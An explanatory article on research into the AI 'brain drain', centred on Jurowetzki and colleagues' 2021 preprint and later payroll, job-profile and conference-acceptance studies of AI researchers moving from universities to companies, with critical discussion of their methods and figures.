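# "The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)": Jurowetzki and colleagues on AI researchers leaving universities for companies

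## The 2021 paper and the career moves it counted

AI brain drain is the net movement of artificial intelligence researchers from universities and public institutes to companies. It is a net movement because some researchers also leave companies for universities. The phrase comes from an older debate about migration, in which brain drain meant the loss of engineers, doctors and scientists to countries that offered them more. The newer sense includes moves within a country, such as a professor taking a company job in the same city. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* raises the concern that universities will lose research driven by curiosity rather than profit, along with their role as independent critics.

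In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) tried to work out from publication records how many AI researchers move from academia to industry, who they are, why they go, and what happens to their influence afterwards. Roman Jurowetzki and Daniel Hain worked at Aalborg University Business School in Denmark. Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos worked at Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, where Mateos-Garcia, an economist, was Director of Data Analytics. The four posted the paper on 2 February 2021 and a revised version on 15 February. They open with Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and in the subtitle they ask whether ordinary university-industry interaction has turned into a "public research brain-drain".

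The paper is a preprint, released without waiting for a journal's peer review. Aalborg University's catalogue lists it as a 36-page working paper. Jurowetzki and Hain returned to the subject with two other co-authors in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a journal article in *AI & Society* that used a different database. The 2021 figures therefore still come from a working paper, although anyone can inspect its code.

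Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked researchers' influence through citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. Citations are a proxy because they record attention, which is easier to count than influence. They also take years to build up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, warns that even its list of the 100 most-cited AI papers can shift as citations accumulate. Citation counts also depend on a researcher's subject, because more people write papers in a fashionable area and cite others' work in it. During the years of the study, that area was deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Deep learning needs a great deal of computing power, which gives companies an advantage.

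### Why companies do basic research at all

Large technology firms publish a good deal of basic AI research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular product. On the usual economic account, a company has little reason to fund such work. Competitors can read the papers, hire the researchers and use the ideas, so the company pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Jurowetzki and colleagues give five reasons why firms do it anyway.

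The most obvious reason is that these firms already have the data and computing power to run experiments that a university department could not afford. There is also a mismatch between what academics work on and what firms need, so a firm that waited for universities to supply its methods might wait a long time. Companies that sell cloud computing, which is processing power and software rented over the internet, can build new methods into products they already offer. Firms that let scientists publish their research can more easily hire those who care about publishing. A dominant firm can also capture most of the benefit of an idea even when its rivals can read about it, because it has the customers.

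The point about talent implies that the drain partly feeds itself, because companies do research to attract researchers, who then do more research. The point about mismatch raises the question of why firms are so eager to hire academics if academic work suits them so badly. The most likely explanation is that they want the skills more than the topics. Publication records cannot settle which of the five reasons matters most, because they show who employed an author but not why the employer paid for the work.

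### From papers to careers

The authors reconstructed careers from the affiliations that researchers put on their papers, without contracts, pay slips or CVs. Each step of the reconstruction affects what counts as a move.

Jurowetzki and colleagues took 786,118 AI papers dated 2000 to 2020 from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific publications that records their authors, institutions, subjects and citations. According to the project's code page, Nesta's *The Privatization of AI Research*, they counted a paper as AI if it had the subject label "deep learning", "machine learning" or "reinforcement learning" (a method in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards). They included papers without a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to formal publications. Including them was sensible because much of the important work in AI circulates as preprints and conference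 papers.

The three labels cover a hospital team that used machine learning once to sort scans, but may miss a logician working on automated planning. The set of authors was also far too big, and Jurowetzki and colleagues themselves describe the number as "implausibly high". Occasional users of machine learning probably account for some of the excess. Mistakes in identifying authors probably add to it, since an algorithm that sorts millions of names will sometimes split one person into several.

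Jurowetzki and colleagues next had to decide which researchers worked for a company. Affiliation lines can name the same institution in different ways. *Institutions and Raw Affiliation String Parsing*, a help page for the newer publication database OpenAlex, gives the example of "MIT, Boston, USA" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", which a program has to recognise as one place. The authors searched each institution's name for terms typical of academic or government bodies, and classed it as industry if they found none.

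Any institution whose name contains none of the search terms is thus counted as industry. This works well for companies, which seldom have "university" in their names. But it would also include a charity, private hospital or independent laboratory whose name contained none of the terms, and a researcher who left a university for one of these would be counted as moving to industry. For their exploratory charts, the authors instead matched institutions to GRID, a catalogue of research organisations that records each one's type. Because the charts and head counts use different classifications, small disagreements between them would be unsurprising.

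Researchers often list several institutions in one year, so the authors assigned each person the institution that appeared on most of that person's papers that year. They kept only researchers whom they could observe for at least five years, long enough to see the direction of a career, and who had appeared on a paper since 2015, which excludes people who left the field long ago. This left 60,701 researchers.

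Repeating the analysis exactly would now be difficult. Microsoft retired the database at the end of 2021 and said it would provide neither new data nor access to old releases after that date, so anyone rerunning the analysis needs a copy from before then.

### One career under the rules

Marta, an invented researcher, starts a doctorate in 2011 and publishes every year. Through 2015, all her papers list her university as her affiliation. In 2016 she spends the summer at a technology company, and one of her four papers that year lists the company instead. The other three still list the university, so she counts as an academic for 2016 under the study's rules.

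In January 2017 she takes a permanent job at the company. Because papers take time to publish, two from her university work appear that year and only one from the new job, so by the majority rule she is still an academic. In 2018 everything she publishes carries the company's name, and the data record her as entering industry, a year late. She now counts as a mover (Jurowetzki and colleagues say "switcher"), someone who starts in academia and later works mainly for a company. In 2020 she goes back to a university as a professor, but she still counts as a mover because Jurowetzki and colleagues did not separate people who returned from people who stayed away.

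Small changes to Marta's story would change how the authors classify her. If the company forbade its staff to publish, her last papers would date from 2017 and name the university. The authors would then count her as a stayer, a researcher seen only with academic affiliations, and include her in the group they compare with the movers. If she had instead left in 2013 for an investment fund and never published again, she would have no paper since 2015 and would drop out of the study. And if she had started her doctorate in 2017, joined the company in 2019 and published for only three years, she would fail the five-year test.

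That last case matters because young researchers who join a company straight after a doctorate are typical recruits with short publication records. Most of these gaps make the counts miss real moves, particularly to secretive employers. The loose definition of industry instead inflates the counts, and the treatment of people who came back overstates how many researchers academia has lost for good. The counts don't show which error is larger, and they are best read as a record of moves by people who kept publishing.

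### What the count came to

The 60,701 researchers fell into three groups.

| Group | Researchers | Share of sample | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia only (stayers) | 54,113 | 89.1% | 1.33 |
| Industry only | 1,837 | 3.0% | 2.78 |
| Academia, then industry (movers) | 4,751 | 7.8% | 4.23 |

About one researcher in thirteen was a mover, but among the 6,588 researchers whom the authors placed in industry at some point, nearly three quarters were. The higher share in industry has a fairly innocent explanation, since almost everyone who publishes AI research learned to do it at a university, and those who published as students have an academic record before any other.

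The differences in average citations are more striking. Movers averaged more than three times as many citations as stayers, and about one and a half times as many as people who had only ever worked in industry. Citations are very unevenly spread, however, so a few highly cited researchers can raise a whole group's average. The averages also do not show whether the citations came before or after the move. Companies may pick people who are already well known, or people may become well known once they have a company's resources, and Jurowetzki and colleagues used statistical models to tell these apart.

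Jurowetzki and colleagues put students and professors in one category, so their total of 4,751 does not show how many of the movers were professors. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of the University of Rochester counted only professors and found far fewer moves. According to a summary of their work in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 221 professors at North American universities accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. The two totals do not contradict each other, since they also cover different regions and periods. A professor's departure is more clearly a loss than a student's, because universities train far more doctoral students than they could ever employ, but they lose a departing professor's teaching and supervision. Gofman and Jin estimated that when departures of tenured professors rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between cases), a university produced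 on average 13% fewer future AI entrepreneurs among the students who graduated four to six years later.

Jurowetzki and colleagues also found that the flow of researchers from academia to industry grew over time. The return flow was smaller, and the net movement towards companies grew as well. Google and Facebook became prominent destinations. An expanding field would produce part of this growth anyway, because more researchers means more job changes of every sort. Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024. The rising number of moves therefore does not by itself show that the average researcher had become more likely to leave.

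Jurowetzki and colleagues looked closely at elite institutions, which they identified using the Nature Index, a ranking based on research output. Of the moves that researchers made out of the top five, 25% were to industry. The ranking is an odd choice for this purpose because it measures strength in the natural sciences, as the headline of its publisher's press release, *Nature Index Annual Tables celebrate institutions and countries* (2020), states. The top five universities in Nature Index's *2020 Research Leaders* (2020) are Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Oxford and the University of Science and Technology of China. Carnegie Mellon, one of the leading sources of AI talent in the 2021 paper, ranks 189th, with less than a tenth of Harvard's score. The 25% therefore describes departures from famous scientific universities, a group that only partly overlaps with the universities that have the strongest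 AI departments.

The remaining 75% of those moves were not to companies. Across the whole dataset, the most common move was from one university to another, and companies were far from dominant in the number of papers. Companies' share of papers was still small in 2024. By Stanford HAI's count, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications that year, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%, excluding papers whose authors' affiliations were unknown. The number of industry papers among each year's 100 most-cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

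Counting AI systems gives nearly the opposite result. According to the United Nations University, over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 came from industry, and several of the largest developers no longer disclose details such as their training code and dataset sizes. A researcher who leaves a university to build one of those models may publish little or nothing about the work, and any count of career moves based on papers would then miss them.

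## Statistical models of who leaves and how their citations change

Jurowetzki and colleagues propose three causes for researchers' moves from universities to companies. In researcher-push, researchers move because of their own preferences, such as higher pay or less teaching. In technology-push, they need more data and computing power than a university can provide. In industry-pull, a company seeks them out.

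Each cause calls for a different remedy. If researchers leave because they lack computing power, a government could keep them in universities by paying for more of it. The same money would do much less if companies were outbidding universities for the people they wanted. But one person can have all three reasons to leave. Someone who trains large neural networks may want a better salary, need more processors than the department owns, and hear from a recruiter in the same month.

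### Which academics left

Jurowetzki and colleagues used a Cox model to find out which academics were more likely to move to industry. The Cox model is a standard tool of survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live, but which works for any event that may not have happened by the time the records end. Someone who still held an academic post in 2020 might have joined a company in 2021, so the model does not treat that person as someone who never leaves. It uses only the fact that they had not moved by 2020.

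Each time somebody moves, the model compares that person with all the academics who could have moved at that point and didn't. If those who go tend to have more citations than those who remain, citations get a positive coefficient. The model has this form:

rate of moving = baseline rate × exp(coefficient × characteristic)

The baseline rate can rise and fall over time in any pattern. Each characteristic multiplies it by a fixed factor called the hazard ratio. This ratio is how many times as likely a move is in a given year for one group as for another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. It equals e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient.

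| Characteristic | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on deep learning, considered alone | 0.568 | 1.76 | Deep-learning researchers and others |
| Works on deep learning, with all controls | 0.177 | 1.19 | Deep-learning researchers and others |
| Citation rank | 0.574 | 1.78 | Most cited and least cited |
| Cumulative citations (logarithm) | 0.386 | 1.31 | One researcher with twice the citations of another |

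These ratios are moderate. If 1% of ordinary academics left for industry each year, about 10% would have left after ten years. With a hazard ratio of 1.76, the figure would be about 16%, and with a ratio of 1.19, about 11%. In both cases, most deep-learning researchers would still be in academia.

The deep-learning estimate shrinks so much because deep-learning researchers differ from their colleagues in other ways that predict a move, including their citations. But they owed some of those citations to the field's popularity, so comparing only researchers with similar citations removes some of deep learning's own effect. The true effect could be anywhere between the two estimates.

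Citation rank is a researcher's position from 0 (least cited) to 1 (most cited) among those observed in a given year. The ratio of 1.78 compares the most cited researcher with the least cited. A researcher at the 90th percentile is only about 26% more likely to move in a given year than one in the middle. Cumulative citations vary far more between people, so the differences in their chances of moving can be larger. A researcher with ten times as many citations as another is about 2.4 times as likely to move in a given year.

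Men were more likely to move than women. Researchers with more papers were slightly less likely to move. This makes sense if companies care more about impact than volume, since a researcher with more papers but the same number of citations has fewer citations per paper.

Closer ties to co-authors in industry also slightly lowered the chance of a move, which is more surprising, since one would expect joint projects to help companies recruit. One guess is that academics who can already use a company's data and machines through a collaboration have less reason to leave, which would fit technology-push.

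The size of the seniority coefficient makes no sense if taken literally. The coefficient is -13.4, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 5.1. One more unit of seniority would divide the chance of moving by about 660,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30 to more than 10 billion. The implausible size probably arises because a Cox model already accounts for elapsed time. If that time is counted from near the beginning of a career, it measures almost the same thing as seniority, and the model can hardly separate their effects. The minus sign still suggests that senior academics move less often.

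### Why the estimates cannot separate the causes

Jurowetzki and colleagues see signs of "cherry-picking" by companies, meaning that firms select the most influential academics and those with the most useful skills. The estimates fit that account well, but they also fit the other two accounts.

The model shows who left for companies, but each pattern fits more than one explanation. Deep-learning researchers might leave because companies want them (industry-pull) or because deep learning needs expensive computing (technology-push). Highly cited researchers probably get more offers, but they may also have the most ambitious experiments in mind. Even a researcher who has always wanted a company job needs an offer to take one. Men may move more because of their preferences or because of how companies recruit.

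"The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)" acknowledges in a footnote that it has no pay data. With data on salaries and job offers, one could test whether people leave when the gap between university and company pay widens, or whether equally well-paid academics leave more often when their university lacks computing power. Records of rejected offers would be even more useful, because they would show when a company tried and failed to recruit someone.

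*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), an essay in *Nature*, cites evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it, so some researchers will give up substantial pay to keep publishing. A study based on publications can only track people who keep publishing, so the movers in the 2021 data probably care more about publishing than movers in general.

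### Comparing movers with similar stayers

The survival model follows researchers only until they move. To measure how moving affected their influence, Jurowetzki and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened to the movers if they had stayed in academia. They couldn't do this by comparing movers with all stayers, because movers were already better cited on average.

They therefore used matching, pairing each mover with a stayer who had a similar average number of papers and citations per year. Stayers have no moving date, so the authors assigned each one a date, called a pseudo-move, to divide their career into a before and an after.

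They then applied difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change in a similar group that did not experience it. Suppose Marta, the invented researcher who joins a technology company, rises from a citation rank of 0.70 before her move to 0.80 just after it. Her partner Jonas, who stays at his university, rises from 0.70 to 0.72 over the same period. The estimated effect of the move is Marta's gain of 0.10 minus Jonas's gain of 0.02, or 0.08.

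That 0.08, or eight percentile points, is the size of the initial gain that Jurowetzki and colleagues estimated. Movers then lost about 0.7 points a year relative to their partners. After t years, a mover's lead in percentile points is therefore:

lead = 8 − 0.7 × t

After five years Marta would still be 4.5 points ahead of where she would have been as an academic. Her lead would disappear after about 11 years, which the paper rounds to about ten. Added up over all the years since the move, her gains in citation rank would outweigh her losses until about year 23, but the data cover only 21 years.

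Movers' own citation ranks stayed roughly level. Their yearly loss is relative to stayers, who rose by about 0.8 percentile points a year, so most of the narrowing comes from academics catching up. Part of the stayers' rise may be automatic, because the ranking includes everyone observed in a given year. As newcomers with few citations join at the bottom, established researchers move up even if they aren't cited more. Movers might rise less because they are already closer to the top. A researcher at the 95th percentile can gain at most five points.

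### Whether the result shows privatisation

Jurowetzki and colleagues' abstract interprets the fading gain as a sign that AI knowledge is being privatised, compared with a world in which these researchers had stayed in academia. Their estimates are an awkward basis for that claim, because the estimated effect of moving is positive for about a decade when movers are compared with matched researchers who stayed. If citation rank were a good measure of researchers' contribution to public knowledge, this result would suggest that moving to a company increased that contribution for most of the observed period.

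How long the lead lasts is also uncertain. Jurowetzki and colleagues fitted a straight line, which assumes that the lead shrinks by the same amount every year. It could instead fall quickly and level off, or hold steady for some years and then collapse. Few movers can be followed long enough to tell, because the flow into industry grew over time and the data stop in 2020. A researcher who joined a company in 2016 contributes at most four later years. Only people who moved by about 2009 could have reached the point where the lead runs out, and they joined companies before the deep-learning boom.

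Privatisation might still be happening, because citations don't measure results that a company keeps secret. Suppose Marta's employer lets her publish two good papers a year but keeps her best idea for a product. Her citation rank might stay high while the public loses the most valuable part of her work. Her rank could also fall even though she publishes everything she finds, because she has moved to a less fashionable subject. Testing the claim directly would require knowing what companies hold back, or at least how much less their researchers publish, a question that later studies examine.

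### Problems with the matching

The reliability of a matched comparison depends on how good the matches are. *Selection on Observables*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives the usual rule that researchers should match only on characteristics from before the event. *A Basic Propensity Score Matching Example for Diff-in-Diff*, a worked tutorial, explains that this is because only earlier values could have influenced who experienced the event.

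Jurowetzki and colleagues describe matching researchers on their average yearly papers and citations, but they do not say whether these averages include years after the move to a company. The project description on Nesta's code page does not clarify this, because it covers how papers were chosen but not how researchers were matched.

If movers were matched to stayers on average citations over the whole period, including the years after the move, the comparison could go wrong in two ways. Suppose Marta averages 10 citations a year before her move and 30 in an equally long period after it, for an overall average of 20. A stayer with the same overall average might have had 20 a year throughout. He would then have been cited twice as often as Marta before she left, and would be a poor guide to how she would have done as an academic. Or he might have gone from 10 to 30 just as she did, in which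 case the comparison would find that her move had no effect, even if it did. The direction of the overall error depends on which kind of match is more common, so one cannot simply adjust the estimate up or down.

Difference-in-differences also assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the event, and matching on earlier citations alone would not ensure this. Companies have good reason to hire people whose reputations are rising. If one of Marta's papers is just becoming famous, it may bring her both a job offer and a higher citation rank, and a rise that was already under way would be counted as an effect of joining the company. Jonas may have had the same average over the previous five years without any such paper.

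The partners may also work on different subjects. A deep-learning researcher and a specialist in a less active area can have similar records in 2012 and very different ones in 2018, wherever they work. Unless the analysis adjusts for subject, some of the eight-point gain could come from working in deep learning rather than from moving to a company.

Finally, a researcher's first company papers may report work that began at a university, and researchers who stop publishing after they move have no later papers to measure. Both problems probably make the citation gain just after a move look larger than it was. Some gain is plausible, since a large company can offer a researcher resources, well-known colleagues and publicity, but its exact size is very uncertain.

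### The 2025 follow-up

In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini used OpenAlex data this time and again found that researchers were increasingly moving into industry, particularly to major technology firms. Young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. The seniority estimate from 2021 was unusable, but its sign is consistent with the finding about young researchers.

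*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, an inventory of 105 studies by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the sample for "The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)" as 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021. Sanders and Schneier describe a model based on nearly seven million papers. The two paper counts may refer to different stages of the analysis, such as AI papers alone and everything the researchers published.

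Sanders and Schneier also report a comparison from the follow-up between two groups of researchers. Very highly cited people with about five years' experience had 100 times the chance of leaving for a company within a year that ten-year veterans with average citations had. The two groups differ in both career length and citations, so the figure does not isolate the effect of either.

Under the 2021 estimates, citations alone would produce a hundredfold difference only if one researcher had about 150,000 times as many citations as the other. Career stage, or companies' particular interest in people who are both young and highly cited, must therefore account for much of the contrast, unless the newer data show a very different pattern. The hundredfold figure is also a model's prediction, and a ratio can be huge when the smaller chance is close to zero. If an average veteran had a one in 2,000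 chance of leaving in the next year, a young star would have a one in 20 chance, so most young stars would still stay.

The follow-up is more pessimistic about what happens after a move, reporting that researchers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact. Novelty measures usually detect unusual combinations of earlier ideas. The follow-up also examines disruption, a measure of whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. The usual index is based on whether later papers cite the paper in question, the older works in its reference list, or both. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with its references, and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that almost no later papers cite the older work. A negative score means that more papers cite the new paper alongside the older work than cite it alone.

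The follow-up study concludes that with more time in industry, researchers "produce less cited, disruptive, and novel science" (quoted by Wu and colleagues). The decline in citations agrees with the downward slope in the 2021 estimates, but those estimates also showed movers gaining at first and staying ahead for about a decade. The follow-up's abstract reports reduced impact after the transition and mentions no initial gain. The newer study may have found no such gain, or it may give more weight to the later decline. Different data and measures could also explain the change, since a citation rank compares a researcher with others, while novelty and disruption describe the papers themselves.

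The results on disruption need a comparison with academics over the same years. Most of the studies that Wu and colleagues collected found falling disruption across science and technology, so a researcher's scores might well have fallen without a change of job. The trend within AI is less clear, as one study in their collection found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014. The measure is also contested. Critics attribute the general decline to the way databases handle papers with no recorded references. Wu and colleagues reject that criticism, and some of them published some of the main evidence for the decline.

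*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) reports that industry teams produced AI papers that were better cited and more disruptive than those of academic teams, while academic teams produced more novel work. The two studies agree about novelty but differ on citations and disruption. They can both be right, because the 2024 study compares teams, while Jurowetzki and colleagues follow individual researchers over time. A company that hires the most influential academics could publish better-cited papers than a university even if each of those academics had less influence than before.

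## Later evidence from pay records, job profiles and conference decisions

Studies based on publications cannot track researchers who stop publishing after they join a company. Two economics papers from spring 2026 fill much of this gap with employment data, one using payroll records and the other online job profiles.

### Following researchers through payroll records

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked people who had published AI papers to employment records held by the US Census Bureau. The records come from state unemployment insurance systems and cover more than 95% of US private-sector employment. They give each worker's employer and quarterly earnings.

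Papers are hard to match to pay records because they give little more than a name and an institution. The authors searched for people with the right name near the institution, then checked whether they had held a job there within two years of the paper's publication. This produced a sample of 42,000 AI researchers, meaning people who published more in AI or a neighbouring field, such as computer vision, than in any other subject. Once someone had published a first paper, the authors could follow that person's jobs between 2001 and 2021, even if they never published another.

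The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The number of AI researchers on university payrolls also grew, from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to about 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry grew faster, from about 3,500 to 22,500.

The share of academics who moved to industry each year also rose, from 2.2% at the start of the 2010s to 3.4% in the early 2020s. In 2021 it reached 6.6% among researchers under 40, compared with 1.1% among older researchers. After 2017, young researchers' moves to large, long-established firms grew, while their moves to other employers stayed flat. About 70% of those who left academia remained in industry over the next five years.

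Akcigit and colleagues also use "industry" loosely, applying it to every employer outside higher education, including hospitals. Health care was a common destination for leavers over 45, so some of the people counted in the 3.4% did not join technology companies.

### Pay as a cause

The payroll records supply the salary figures that Jurowetzki and colleagues lacked, and they show a large gap between industry and academia among the best-paid researchers. In 2021 an AI researcher in industry needed about $1.94 million a year to rank in the top 1%, up from $595,000 in 2001. In academia the threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. (Figures are in 2015 dollars.) The industry figure is probably too low because it excludes unexercised stock options. The gap between the two thresholds grew by about 400%, compared with 75% for scientists in general.

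This makes pay a more credible cause of the AI brain drain, but the evidence is mostly about timing. Top industry pay began rising sharply in the early 2010s, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests, and departures from universities rose over the same decade. Companies were also buying the computers that deep learning needs. Someone who left in 2015 might have gone for the salary or for the computers, and we can't tell which from pay records.

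The top 1% are also a poor guide to the typical researcher. Between 2011 and 2021, men working on AI earned an average of about $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women earned about $113,000 and $77,000. These differences are large but far smaller than $1.94 million. The academic averages are low partly because they include doctoral students and part-time teachers.

The pay data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and the hiring race that followed. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that people with PhDs in corporate research jobs can earn up to five times the average professor's salary of $155,000, and that Meta was offering some experienced researchers packages of seven or eight figures. If those reports are representative, the pay gap has widened since 2021.

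### What researchers produced after leaving

To measure how leaving academia changes a researcher's work, Akcigit and colleagues used an event study, which tracks an outcome year by year before and after an event. They compared people who left for industry with people who moved between academic jobs. This comparison is better than the 2021 study's comparison with stayers, because everyone in it was willing to change jobs. They also compared people of the same age, in the same field and in the same year.

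They left out the year just before each move, when someone looking for a job may already be doing less research. They also counted only researchers who spent at least four years in academia before the move and at least four outside it afterwards, so the results describe people who left for good, or at least for a long time. Marta, who went back to a university after three years, would probably be excluded.

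| Outcome | Leavers' average before the move | Change three years after, relative to academic job changers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publishing a paper in a year | 65% | 30 points lower |
| Papers per year | 2.09 | 64% lower |
| Chance of a patent in a year | 4% | 6 points higher |
| Patents per year | 0.06 | 530% higher |
| Earnings | about $57,000 | 63% higher |

The 530% increase in patents looks large because leavers started with an average of only 0.06 a year. Applied to that average, it means about 0.38 patents a year, or roughly one every two and a half years. The same calculation takes papers from 2.09 a year to about 0.7, a loss of more than four papers for each extra patent.

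Akcigit and colleagues see a shift from open science towards proprietary innovation. The fall in papers supports a shift away from open science, and it is too large for any plausible flaw in the method to explain entirely. The patents are weaker evidence about what replaced the papers. A patent gives its owner exclusive rights but also makes the invention public, whereas a company can keep a training method secret without filing anything. Much of the work done by researchers who left probably appears in neither papers nor patents.

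The two groups were also less alike than the design suggests. They were about equally likely to publish in a given year, but the academic job changers wrote 3.39 papers a year before moving, compared with 2.09 for the leavers. The leavers also earned about 37% less. They may have included more postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) and fewer professors, even at the same age. Their 63% relative gain would have brought them roughly level with the academics who changed jobs. The average leaver may therefore have been choosing between a company salary and a poorly paid temporary post, and the pay gap between professors and star engineers may have had little to do with the decision.

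The comparison would exaggerate the leavers' decline if moving to a new university made people more productive, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the decline. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) reports that professors' output and citations stayed close to their earlier trends after they moved between universities, and that the clearest change was in whom they worked with.

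Payroll records also handle part-time arrangements badly. Akcigit and colleagues place each person with the employer that pays them most. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards, but consulting fees usually don't appear in the records, so the true share is higher. Payroll records can also overstate departures when researchers take leave. According to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, Alexander Imas joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic, all while on leave from their universities. A payroll study would probably count all three as having left, although they may go back.

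### What a conference acceptance does to a career

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used profiles on a professional networking site to trace the job histories of about 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences. Among people who finished a PhD in 2005, 5% worked at a top technology firm (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM) three years later, and 26% had a tenure-track job, meaning one that can lead to a permanent professorship. For those who finished in 2020, the shares were 11% and 15%.

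Those trends don't show whether companies recruited researchers or researchers sought out company jobs. To find out, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes rejected submissions and referees' reports as well as accepted papers. An acceptance gives employers new evidence of an author's ability, but it doesn't change the author's university salary, the department's computing resources or how much the author likes teaching. If accepted authors then move to companies more often than otherwise similar rejected authors, the most likely reason is that companies are recruiting them, which is the industry-pull explanation.

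The test works only if accepted and rejected authors really are similar, and on average they aren't, since better papers get in more often. But there is a good deal of luck in the middle of the range. Miserocchi and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, in which 60% of accepted papers failed when a different editor handled a second review. The authors exploited this luck by giving some rejected authors more weight than others:

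weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is an author's estimated chance of acceptance, given the referees' scores and the author's age, education, publications and earlier jobs. A rejected author with a 75% chance gets a weight of 3, while one with a 10% chance gets a weight of about 1/9. After weighting, the rejected group closely resembles the accepted group.

Among authors who were not already at a top firm, acceptance raised the share working at one by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. Students and postdocs accounted for much of this increase, with an effect of 9.4 points by the third year. The effect for established academics was about 2 points. Acceptance thus matters most for people who have not yet settled into an academic career, and universities may lose them before employing them as professors. The overall effect also includes people whom top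 firms hired from smaller companies, and those moves are no loss to academia.

Among students and postdocs, acceptance had a lasting effect on moves to top firms only for men. Acceptance made women about 7 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track job one to two years later, but did not improve men's chances of getting one. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may partly explain this.

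This is the best evidence so far that companies actively recruit on research ability. However, accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores after the weighting (6.54 against 6.16 on a ten-point scale), so some of the effect may come from better work that employers would have noticed anyway. The evidence also doesn't rule out the other causes, since a student may accept Google's offer for the money or the computers.

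### Publishing after a move to a top firm

Miserocchi and colleagues also compared researchers whose first observed move was to a top firm with those whose first observed move was to a tenure-track job. Those who joined top firms had been publishing more before the move, especially in AI. Five years after the move, their yearly publications were down 57% relative to the tenure-track group, with AI papers down 46% and other computer science papers down 65%.

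These percentages overstate how far a typical mover's own output fell. Each one divides a gap between two groups by the top-firm movers' earlier output, and part of that gap comes from new professors publishing more over the period. In absolute terms, the shortfall was 0.28 papers per person per year. The figures also cover only conference papers, so they leave out other company publications, such as technical reports on company websites.

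Miserocchi and colleagues calculated from the shortfall that about 1,050 AI papers a year, and 1,978 in other areas of computer science, are missing because researchers chose top firms over academic posts. Those totals imply roughly 10,700 movers. They treat the estimate with caution. The loss would be smaller if people publish unusually heavily to attract a top firm, because their output would have fallen anyway. It would be larger if their output was growing faster than that of future professors and would have continued to do so.

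Another problem probably makes the number too high. Universities have a limited number of tenure-track jobs, so when a strong candidate goes to Google, the university usually hires someone else, who also writes papers. The public loses only the difference between the two candidates' output, which could be much less than everything the first would have written. Even at face value, 1,050 papers is under half a percent of the roughly 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, although papers at leading conferences matter more than the average publication.

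The effect on the best work was mixed. Researchers who moved to top firms became about 11 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year that was later cited, from a starting point of 26%. Their chance of producing highly cited AI work rose by 0.4 points relative to the tenure-track group, from a base of 0.8%, while their chance of producing highly cited work in other computer science fell by a similar amount. In the third year after the move, the AI gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

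Limiting the top of the industry to six firms is narrow and dated, since a researcher who joined OpenAI or Anthropic does not count as a top-firm mover. The ICLR analysis covers people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, so it also mostly predates the current market. Its job histories are self-reported and leave out people without a profile, though acceptance did not make authors more likely to report a full-time job.

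### Why the figures differ

| | Jurowetzki and colleagues | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of job histories | Affiliations on papers | US payroll records | Online profiles |
| Researchers | 60,701 | 42,000 | About 150,000 |
| Comparison group for movers | Similar stayers | Academics changing jobs | New tenure-track staff |
| Main result after a move | Citation rank 8 points higher, then fading | 64% fewer papers after three years | 57% fewer papers after five years |

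The most obvious conflict is between the 3% of researchers whom Jurowetzki and colleagues placed solely in industry and the 68% whom Akcigit and colleagues found working there. Different definitions explain part of the gap. The 3% excludes anyone who had ever been mainly an academic, and including researchers who moved between academia and industry raises the share with any time in industry to about 11%. The 68% counts everyone working in industry in 2019, whatever they had done before.

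Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the 2021 study's reliance on publications. Someone who wrote three AI papers during a doctorate and then left for a bank drops out of that study, but the payroll study still counts them as an AI researcher in industry. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, industry had 68% of the researchers but only 32% of the AI papers, so academics wrote about four and a half times as many papers per head as industry researchers.

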